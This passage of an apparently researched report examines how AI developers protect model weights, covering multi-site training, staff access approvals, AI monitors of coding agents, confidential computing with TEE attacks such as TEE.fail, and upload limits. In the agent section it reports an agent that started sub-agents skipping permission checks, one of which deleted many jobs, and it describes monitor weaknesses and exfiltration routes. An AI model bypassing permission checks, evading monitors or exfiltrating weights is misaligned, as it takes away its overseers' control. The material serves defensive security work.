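Research on training with infrequent communication gives some idea of how much it worsens model performance. Much of this research builds on DiLoCo, in which each site takes many steps alone before the sites average their changes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested intervals of 30 to 240 steps on small models with 178 million parameters. Going from 30 to 240 steps raised DiLoCo's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.950 to 3.008. Another way of combining the changes gave a lower loss at every interval.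 With 20-second steps, however, a day of pre-training is 4,320 steps, 18 times the longest interval tested. RL steps often take longer. At five minutes each, a day is 288 steps, which is much closer to the tested range, though results from pre-training may not carry over to RL.

The courier's travel time is another drawback. The sites can wait for the drives, which leaves expensive hardware idle, or continue training and apply the combined changes late. *GeoMesh* (2026) reports that late updates of this kind made a model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, 11.7 percent worse for the same amount of training data.

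Google has the strongest results for sites joined by a network. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step through a central synchronizer, which doesn't wait for slow or broken sites. In tests, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched the quality of conventionally trained ones. With simulated failures on 1.2 million chips, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the conventional method. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

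These results make multi-site training much cheaper, but they do little to resolve the conflict with the draft standard. The sites send pieces of the model itself, and after 24 steps every piece has crossed the link. At two bytes per parameter, the 12-billion-parameter model is 24 GB, which a link of that speed can carry in about 40 to 100 seconds. An attacker could therefore steal the model over any connection fast enough for this kind of training. The synchronizer also keeps a complete copy of the weights on ordinary servers, which would need the same protection as the accelerators.

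Whether the conflict can be eased therefore depends mostly on the links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether several encryption devices in series can protect a long-distance connection against the most capable states. If so, they could permit these links, and multi-site training would become possible at SL5 with roughly the methods Google has tested, though so far only on models more than 100 times smaller than the invented developer's. Research on multi-site training has done little to answer the question. *ScaleAcross* (2026) observes that earlier work largely ignored the design of the network between data centers, even for performance.

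Another approach is to make the data sent over the link less useful to a thief. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long and Koneputugodage, 2026) proposes a way for many participants to train and run a model together without any of them being able to extract it. The method is designed for volunteers who don't trust each other, so a developer would have to show that it also works at frontier scale and against a state that has broken into several sites at once. Until then, a developer that wants SL5 for its largest training run needs a single site with enough power for the whole run, and has to choose that site years before it knows how large the run will be.

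## Letting engineers and AI agents work on weights without taking them

Even if a developer seals its training cluster off from outsiders, its own staff still have to work on the model. Engineers repair training runs, researchers study the model's behavior and operators keep the service running. They all rely on the weights every day but rarely need the weight file itself.

### Who needs to read the file

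In most of these jobs a program has to read the weights, while the person who started it needs only what the program computes.

| Job | What the program reads | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | All the weights, continuously | Error curves, fault messages, hardware status |
| Debugging | The weights around a fault | Logs, statistics, sometimes a few raw values |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights | Test scores and a way to query the new version |
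| Interpretability research | All the weights and the model's intermediate results | Measurements |
| Serving operations | All the weights | Speed, error rates, a way to restart a replica |

Debugging is the hardest case because nobody knows in advance which weights will matter. Even so, an engineer investigating the 32 damaged parameters in Meta's training run would need to see only those and some of their neighbors, a few kilobytes out of terabytes. Many existing tools expect the whole file, so the developer has to rewrite them before it can remove their users' access to the file.

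An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows why it matters to let people use a model without being able to copy its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. The key gave access to models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

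### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at the hypothetical developer wants to know whether the production model can tell a test from real use. She needs its activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model produces an answer.

Suppose an engineer wants to run 10,000 test prompts through a model. Her account has no standing access to the weights, so a stolen password is not enough to open the file. She can submit a request that names the model version, the prompts, the code she wants to run and the output she expects. The permission expires after eight hours, even if the job has not finished.

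A second person then has to approve the request. The approver should understand the work well enough to ask why the work needs a particular layer, and should not have a deadline that depends on the decision. This step stops a thief with one stolen account or a single dishonest employee, but not two people who cooperate, which is why the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the approvers.

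The approval covers one exact piece of code. A reviewer checks it, the build system signs it, and the cluster won't run anything else. If the engineer changes a line, the code needs a new signature. The job runs on a research copy of the production model, since experimental code on a live replica could disrupt customers' service or read their data.

The interface that returns her results needs the most thought. Say the model has 120 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. If her prompts contain 5 million tokens, the activations take up 160 GB for a single layer and 19.2 TB for all 120, almost ten times the size of the served weights. A channel with enough capacity for her raw data could therefore also carry out the whole model. Activations can also reveal weights directly, because anyone with enough inputs and outputs of a simple layer can solve for its weights.

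She doesn't need the raw data, though, because she only wants to train a probe, a small classifier that detects one concept in the activations. Inside the cluster, the job can train a probe for each layer, delete the activations and return the 120 probes with their accuracy scores, about 4 MB in total.

The system logs who requested the job, who approved it, which code ran and how many bytes it returned. Neither the requester nor the cluster's administrators can edit the log. A reviewer must later compare it with the request, which makes it easy to spot a job that returned 40 GB when the request specified 4 MB.

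If 200 researchers each submit 10 requests a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing occupies about 21 people full time. The developer can reduce that by approving common measurements in advance. If 95 percent of requests use approved code with new prompts, and only the rest need human review, the reviews take about eight hours a day, or one person's job. Most of the saving depends on engineers building a good library of measurements, which is ordinary software work that security plans tend to leave out.

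### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar sequence. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Employees' devices run only software on an approved list. In the code repositories most important to weights and security, engineers must sign every change cryptographically, designated teams own the critical parts, and some changes need extra reviewers.

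Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls on weights, several of which make stolen credentials less useful. Privileged cloud accounts must re-authenticate every hour, only approved company devices can sign in to systems that contain weights, and sensitive operations fail if the request comes from outside approved network locations. The August report listed the same ten, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six without saying which. Outsiders therefore know which controls exist but much less about how completely they apply.

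Anthropic claims only that these protections work against "basic" insiders, not "sophisticated" ones. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill or motive. The researcher in the example would count as sophisticated because she can request access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, but a disgruntled engineer who works on Anthropic's serving systems would fall outside the company's stated scope. Two-party approval makes theft harder for that engineer too, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it is enough.

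By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to reach what its safety roadmap calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it has comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development activities and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. Central records could reveal links between events that look harmless separately, such as an access request, a code change and a large transfer by the same account. They would also describe the company's most sensitive systems in detail, so they need their own strict access rules.

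These are one company's descriptions of its own controls, and they are no guide to what OpenAI or Google DeepMind do internally.

### Five levels of trust in staff

Vetting is meant to establish who employees are, and it supplements the access controls that limit what they can do. The draft SL5 standard assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure, with the top level for custodians of the weights.

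| Level | What the draft asks of the employee |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard nondisclosure agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges the two-person rules |
| SenL-5 | Also follows custodian procedures and accepts restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a background form modeled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

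At least one SenL-5 custodian must also take part in every two-person approval of an operation on weights. If each of the invented developer's 2,000 daily requests needed such approval, a handful of custodians could not keep up. The draft lets each organization define which actions need two people, so a workable reading is that custodians must approve copying weights, moving them and admitting new code, but approved code can run without them.

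Thiergart and colleagues consider the scheme the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, but doubt that it is strong enough. A company can check recruits using only sources it can lawfully access, while a hostile intelligence service may spend years preparing a recruit's history. It is also unclear how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. The draft suggests that developers may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers.

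Gekker and colleagues likewise call for government support, but they also want clearance-like systems that laboratories can run outside classified programs, with dedicated security officers and access based on need to know. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes personnel security one of five parts of a proposed national program. Government clearances normally require US citizenship, and many AI researchers are foreign, so a developer that required clearances for everyone near the weights would lose some of the people who know the model best. This is a good reason to keep the number of custodians small and let everyone else work through interfaces.

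### When the person at the keyboard is an AI agent

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, now do much of the work. In its August risk report, Anthropic says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). An agent that fixes a training job needs credentials for the training cluster, just as an engineer does.

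*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that misaligned models pose the same insider risks as human personnel. It uses a US government definition under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", which avoids the dispute over whether a model can have bad intentions. An agent can misuse the same credential whether it misunderstands its task, has been manipulated by an attacker or is pursuing goals of its own. The draft SL5 standard also treats misaligned models as a form of insider threat, though version 0.1 has no measures specific to them.

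Some protections that work on employees don't work on AI agents. An agent has no references to check, and a nondisclosure agreement won't deter it. Where two people must approve an action, a second copy of the same model should not count as the second person, because both copies may share the same flaw. Other protections work better on agents than on people. A developer can record everything an agent reads and writes, which few employees would tolerate. The developer can also give the agent a new credential for each task that grants less access than its user's own and expires when the task ends.

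The number of requests is the bigger problem. If agents increase the hypothetical developer's requests tenfold, the 5 percent that need human review will come to 1,000 a day, which is more than ten people's full-time work. Reviewers under that pressure stop reading carefully. Anthropic reported in February that a majority of its users let its coding agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. It also found that people reviewed other commands poorly, probably because they almost never found anything malicious.

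Anthropic therefore uses models to monitor models. In February, an AI supervisor checked at least 10 percent of the coding agent's edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees, and raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarized these flags, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts a week, rising to about 50 by August. The supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 invented attack scenarios and did better on three smaller sets. These results are good, but the cases were mostly artificial, and Anthropic had not tested the filter that discards most of the flags. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, later spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

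Since review can't keep up, restricting what an agent can reach is safer. Anthropic's engineers call this containment and say they have put the most effort into it, although many of their most surprising security failures have also occurred there. For weights, containment means that agents use the same interface as the researcher in the example, on machines that don't hold the weights. An agent can then submit a thousand experiments overnight, and a mistake in one of them wastes computing time.

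### What it costs, and how it fails

The main argument against strict controls is that they slow research, but there is little public evidence of how much. Anthropic has built prototype environments that subject its key workflows to extreme security practices, mostly to test how much these practices reduce productivity, but its October 2026 update gives no figures. In May, the company was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon, which suggests that the loss of productivity looked tolerable, at least for inference. Research is harder because researchers often don't know what to measure next until they see the previous result. If an experiment takes ten minutes and its approval takes a day, they will study a weaker model instead or ask for an exception.

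Exceptions usually weaken these systems over time. For example, an engineer gets direct access to fix an urgent fault and keeps it after the fault is fixed. Agents' access can grow in the same way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which models a laboratory with controls like Anthropic's, notes that a deployed model's access to internal resources can expand over time. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps.

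An incident from the August report shows how long an exception can last unnoticed. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The filters don't protect weights, but any control could fail in the same way. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the gap produced no warnings.

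In the other incident, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the deletion, and an agent that had only read something would probably have gone unnoticed. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters, according to ai.rud.is.

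A developer can look for the same decay in its own records. Every exception should have an owner and an end date, and almost none should be past its end date. Bad signs include approvals that take three seconds, two colleagues who always approve each other, emergency access that somebody uses every week, and a year without a refusal. The developer can test its approvers by occasionally submitting a request they should refuse, and test its logs by checking that accounts known to be active appear in them.

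## Serving weights on cloud partners' machines

A developer can decide which of its own engineers may work with the weights, but it has no such control over its cloud providers' employees. The invented developer's three cloud providers hire the technicians, guard the buildings and replace broken parts. They also run the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into the virtual machines customers rent, and the administrative systems that can copy, reconfigure or shut down those machines.

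On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the hypervisor or has physical access can read the weights in main memory or on the connections between chips, as Asad and Grunseid note in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A contract can forbid this, and a cloud company caught stealing from one customer would lose many others. Confidential inference is meant to protect the weights even if the cloud company breaks the contract. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that even the server's operating system cannot read.

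### From encrypted file to running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, sets out a detailed design for this. It gives design principles and does not describe how Anthropic serves its own models. In its design, a server gets the weights as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and copies the encrypted file to the host's storage. The design assumes that an attacker may be able to copy this file.
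2. The host starts a small program inside the TEE, called the enclave program. As it starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software.
3. The enclave program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs an attestation document, which contains the software's fingerprints and the public key.
4. The enclave program sends this document to a key service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.
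5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but can't open it, because the private key never leaves the enclave.
6. The enclave program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, loads the model and starts answering requests.

These checks protect the weights only if the approved software doesn't leak them. The enclave program can decrypt the weights, so one extra line of code could send them out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the developer and the host both read the source code. Each should also build the program independently and check that the results are identical, because whoever builds it could otherwise add something that isn't in the source.

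If the developer replaces a flawed enclave program but forgets to withdraw the old version's approval, an attacker can still start the old version, pass the check and exploit the flaw. The key service must also refuse any enclave running in debug mode, which lets outsiders read the program's memory.

### Who controls the key service

The most convenient option is the host's own key service, which often already supports attestation. But the host has physical and network access to that service, so the developer is again trusting the host not to misuse that access. An outsider who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account could also change the access policy and decrypt the weights without using an enclave.

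Alternatively, the developer can run a key service on its own machines. This keeps the host out of key management, but the developer has to build the service securely, connect it to every region and check attestation documents, and mistakes in those checks are easy to make. The strictest option is to generate and keep the key inside the TEE, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key service would have to run without interruption to avoid losing the key.

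The hypothetical developer would probably choose to run its own key service. If each of its 20,000 servers restarts once a week, the service releases a key about every 30 seconds. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when it is needed, but that is impossible at this rate. The developer can instead compare every release with its record of which servers were due to start, and investigate any that don't match.

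### Built-in protection and bridged accelerators

The protected area has to include the accelerators, because the model runs on them. Some accelerators have the necessary features built in. They isolate their own memory, exchange encrypted data, switch off debugging and sign attestation documents. Other designs "bridge" an ordinary accelerator to a protected CPU by letting only the enclave use the accelerator.

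| Design | Where the weights are unencrypted | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in, with the key sent only to the accelerator | Accelerator | The accelerator and its maker |
| Built-in, together with a protected CPU | CPU enclave and accelerator | Both chips and their makers |
| Bridged | CPU enclave, accelerator and the connection between them | The CPU, whatever reserves the accelerator for the enclave, and anyone who can reach the connection |

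Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight" because the data travels unencrypted between the two chips. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have built-in protection that works with a protected CPU from Intel or AMD.

Asad and Grunseid describe the weights in the GPU's own memory as encrypted, which contradicts *CloakLM*. But they measured only speed and did not test the security features, so it is safer to assume that the weights are unencrypted.

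In all three designs, the developer still relies on the enclave program, the system that builds it, the key service and the manufacturers' signing keys. The host can also still switch the machines off.

### Physical attacks and gaps in current chips

In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack on the latest protected processors from Intel and AMD. A similar attack called Battering RAM had come out a few weeks earlier. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both use a device that sits between a server's memory and its memory slots. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the TEE.fail device at about $1,000. Both attacks work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so repetitions are visible from outside. Fixing this means changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting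 for that unrealistic as of 2026.

TEE.fail is especially serious for model weights because it can extract the keys that sign attestation documents, even from fully updated machines. The researchers used these keys to run AI workloads without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. In the sequence above, the key service would receive a document with a valid signature and send the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

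That machine might not even belong to the cloud host. If the key service accepts any genuine chip, a thief could buy a server and extract its signing key. The service should therefore accept only chips that the developer knows are in a particular building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses how to establish which data center a confidential virtual machine is running in.

Intel and AMD responded that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek. Research on attestation often excludes these attacks too, as *PAL*M* (2026) does. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded cloud data centers resist them better, since somebody has to install the device. This is reassuring about outsiders, but less so if the developer is worried about the host, which employs the guards. Some attacks don't need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction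 to AMD's technology, cites a 2026 paper that used only software to extract the secret from which an older generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys.

Thiergart and colleagues find three gaps between current commercial accelerators and the draft SL5 standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) instead of the GPU itself, so breaking the CPU's protection also exposes the GPU. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Current designs also don't prevent "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines individually harmless and approved operations into a sequence that leaks data.

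Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, would address the first and third gaps by removing the CPU from the trusted part of the system and having the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations. Developers could also merge many operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data in any combination. That wouldn't require the chipmaker's help but could make the software harder to write. Hardware changes take years because the chipmaker has to include them before it completes the design.

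### What protection costs, and what the clouds offer

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares two small models running with and without protection on a Google Cloud machine with one H100 GPU. To match the unprotected machine's output, the protected machine would have needed 17.7 percent more capacity for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1 percent more for a 30-billion-parameter one. Answers also took 22 to 28 percent longer to start.

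Asad and Grunseid measured much smaller slowdowns on NVIDIA's newer B200. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5 percent of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3 percent on eight. These figures required careful tuning, and standard serving software could lose 30 to 40 percent.

Much of the difference comes from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU, because it adds about 12 microseconds per command. Software that sends a separate command for every small operation adds this delay hundreds of times for each step of an answer. The developer can avoid most of it by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it as a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the protected machine's time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the unprotected machine's. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software and so benefits from low overhead figures,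 but they ran each comparison on the same hardware and documented their settings.

The invented developer, with 160,000 accelerators, would have to rent about 5,000 more to make up for a 3 percent loss, or about 34,000 more at the H100 test's 21 percent. Loading the weights is a smaller problem, because each GPU can receive about 10 GB of encrypted data a second and so load its 125 GB share in less than 15 seconds.

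Model size is a bigger obstacle. According to Google's documentation, its confidential H100 service requires the machine type that Wang and colleagues used, which has a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. A 2 TB model would need at least 25 of those GPUs. It also wouldn't fit on an eight-GPU B200 server, which has just under 1.5 TB of usable GPU memory.

The traffic between a replica's two servers may also fall outside the protection. *CloakLM* notes that NVIDIA's encryption covers GPUs joined by its NVLink connections but not the wider network between racks. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and consider it structurally harder to protect. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one protected rack, could hold an entire 16-accelerator replica, but the developer would have to find a host that offers the system in confidential mode in the regions it needs.

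The three largest clouds differ in what they protect. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted that their design needs more guarantees than Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential VMs with Confidential Space, and Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs provide. Amazon designed its Nitro system to prevent access by its own operators and includes that guarantee in its service terms. The security firm NCC Group has reviewed the claim. Both benchmarks covered only NVIDIA GPUs, so a developer that uses Google's TPUs or another company's chips needs separate evidence about them.

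### Scrambling the weights in memory

*CloakLM*, from June 2026, offers some protection against people who get a raw copy of the accelerator's memory. Serving software usually stores the weights in long unbroken stretches, in layer order, so a thief can easily reassemble them. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the pieces across memory. It also fills the spare capacity of the connection between CPU and GPU with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

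Without CloakLM, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time. The dummy traffic also increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

The overhead is modest. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for an 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds longer for a 30-billion-parameter one, and each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. Serving speed did not measurably change as long as reshuffles were rare.

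The test attacker tried different orders of the pieces until the model's output matched a known correct answer. A better attacker might recognize neighboring pieces by their contents, since the weights are still unencrypted. The researchers also emulated one of the two attacks in software instead of tapping a real connection.

CloakLM's main limitation for a developer worried about its cloud host is that it depends on the server's operating system, hypervisor and firmware being trustworthy. It could hinder a technician with a probe or another customer on the same hardware, but a cloud company can defeat it by using its control of the hypervisor. CloakLM is therefore best used with confidential computing, which is designed to stop the hypervisor from reading a workload's memory.

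### Did Anthropic promise protection from its own hosts?

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its Claude models. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. At the time, it committed the company to being "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, who might try to steal the weights of certain models.

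Habryka argued that this had to include espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He thought the weights were probably in ordinary data centers, because Claude was available in so many of the companies' regions. If a senior executive approved the theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access. It could alter entry records or redirect a new Claude server to a different machine, and a competent team could then extract the weights. Habryka did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, but he considered it incompatible with the policy. He estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year.

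Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss specific partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote that a May 14, 2025 policy change addressed the concern. The change excluded all "sophisticated insiders", a category that depends on access to systems that process weights.

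Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners or that executives would approve such a theft. He was mainly concerned about terrorists and other small groups and did not think this scenario added much to the risk from them.

Karnofsky and Habryka then disagreed about the word "insider". Karnofsky thought it could naturally include people at partner companies. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff, and that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the commitment instead of 50 to 100. The policy's changelog, as reproduced in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives Habryka some support. It justifies the May 2025 exclusion partly by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft,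 a phrase that does not fit the staff of three cloud companies well.

Karnofsky then explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorized access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems. On that reading, a cloud technician who can reach the server but has no permission to access the weights is still an attacker Anthropic promised to stop. Karnofsky believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. Habryka still doubted that Anthropic was well protected. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether someone with physical access could get the weights out, and neither had public evidence to settle that.

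Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the version in force from July 2026 neither defines "insider" nor mentions cloud hosts. It describes what a developer should be able to argue about the safety of future models, rather than listing required controls. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. "Other insiders" could be read to include a host's staff, but this remains unclear.

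The same version recommends security of roughly RAND's SL4 for such models, but adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google joined such a regime, a competing developer could host its weights with Google without defending against Google. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

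### Evidence to ask for before sending the weights

A developer can avoid this kind of dispute by stating in its contract and its own security policy whether the host's staff and executives count as potential attackers. If they do, the developer should ask the host for evidence on at least the following points.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Which protections are switched on? | Attestation documents from production servers in every region, covering CPUs, accelerators and the links between them |
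| Where is each machine? | A list of chip identities for each building, which the developer checks on site |
| Who can release the key? | A key service outside the host's control, with a log the host can't edit |
| What can the host's administrators do remotely? | An independent review of their access, including the power to copy or reconfigure machines |
| Who can touch the hardware? | Entry and repair records, camera coverage and inspections for added devices |
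| How much data can leave the site? | The enforced egress limit, and test results showing that it works |

Habryka objects that the host produces much of this evidence and could falsify it. Building entry records are of little use if the servers are somewhere else. The developer should therefore insist on unannounced visits in which its own staff choose servers at random, open them and compare the chips with the list. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. A cloud customer never takes delivery, so its contract has to give it the right to run these tests on the host's machines.

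The developer can test the key service without relying on the host's records. It should send key requests from an enclave in debug mode, a server with outdated firmware, a retired version of the enclave program and a genuine chip that isn't on the list. If any of these requests succeeds, the developer should fix the key service before sending the weights.

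## Limiting how much data can leave an inference site

Suppose a thief controls every server in one of the invented developer's regions and can read the weights in memory. A fast line could carry the 2 TB of weights out of the building in less than half an hour. But customers of that region receive only about 100 GB of text a day. If a device at the edge of the site limits outgoing data to that amount, the theft takes at least 20 days, whatever software the thief has installed inside.

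### How long a theft takes

The calculation behind an egress limit is a single division:

minimum days to leak = weight size ÷ usable outgoing data per day

Usable data is the part of the outgoing traffic that a thief can replace with weights. The cautious assumption is that the thief can use all of it. If the developer caps each replica, each region and the whole fleet at its own average traffic, the results are as follows.

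| What the thief controls | Usable data per day | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| One replica | 200 MB | 10,000 days |
| One of 20 equal regions | 100 GB | 20 days |
| One of ten equal regions, with the same total traffic | 200 GB | 10 days |
| Every region | 2 TB | 1 day |

The last row is the most worrying because one flaw in the shared software could give an attacker access to every region. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each.

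A commenter on that post objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. That is probably right, and a thief who can use only a tenth of the traffic unnoticed needs ten times as long. But the cap is there in case nobody notices, and it gives the people watching the system a known minimum time to react.

### Greenblatt's proposal and its adoption

The best-known version of the idea is Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2024, although he thought the basic proposal was already familiar. He hoped upload limits could prevent theft of the weights over the network, not just delay it, which would be possible if a model's entire output over its lifetime were smaller than its weights.

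His argument started from the rule of thumb that a developer gets the most capable model from a given training budget by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer that expected to generate vastly more tokens than it trained on would do better to spend more on training. The number of tokens a top model generates might therefore be fairly close to its number of parameters. He imagined a future model writing a short book for everyone on Earth. The books would total 800 trillion tokens, which might compress to 10 TB, compared with 100 TB for the model's weights.

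The invented developer, however, generates about a trillion tokens a day with a 2-trillion-parameter model, so the number of tokens it generates reaches the parameter count in two days. Even at the 0.1 bits per token that Greenblatt called optimistic, its output would total 12.5 GB a day and match the size of the weights in 160 days. He did warn that the method would work less well for models that are cheap to run and heavily used, which describes many commercial models.

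Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force attackers to get past a data center's physical security. He put the chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense, even without strong guarantees, at about 60 percent. He based these estimates on 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion, and said he was not a security expert. He also noted that a cap does not stop an intruder from running the model where it is or smuggling out a storage device.

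In May 2025, Anthropic included "preliminary" egress controls in its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It called these controls more experimental than the other protections and gave no figures for the limits. To set any limit, the company first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect attacks. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that attackers would find it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, so they were presumably not that low yet. It also saw the controls as preparation for isolated networks, in case those become necessary.

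The draft SL5 standard makes the cap central. Its control SC-7(10) covers the hardware limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave, which should hold even if nobody detects a theft. Each organization sets its own limit, based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. The control explicitly assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Where that is false, Thiergart and colleagues require other controls instead. The assumption is false for the invented developer's public service, because one day's text is as large as the weights. It is far more plausible for a model that only the developer's own researchers use.

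### Compressing the text

A developer can tighten the cap without turning customers away by compressing the outgoing text. Greenblatt proposed using a second, weaker model for this, one whose theft the developer could tolerate. The strong model runs at an inner site whose outgoing data is capped, and identical copies of the weak model run inside and outside that site.

1. The outer site receives a customer's request and passes it in. Incoming data does not count toward the cap.
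2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The weak model inside reads the answer and calculates, for each token, the probability p that it would have given that token. The encoder spends about −log₂ p bits on it. A token the weak model considered 90 percent likely costs 0.15 bits, and one it considered 1 percent likely costs 6.6.
4. The weak model outside makes the same predictions and uses the bits to recover the exact text, which the outer site sends to the customer.

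The better the weak model predicts the strong one, the less data has to leave the site. In a small experiment for Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger trained a small model to imitate a larger one and compressed the output to below 1 bit per token, compared with about 16 bits for uncompressed text. He used weak models with no randomness in their answers, which makes them easier to predict.

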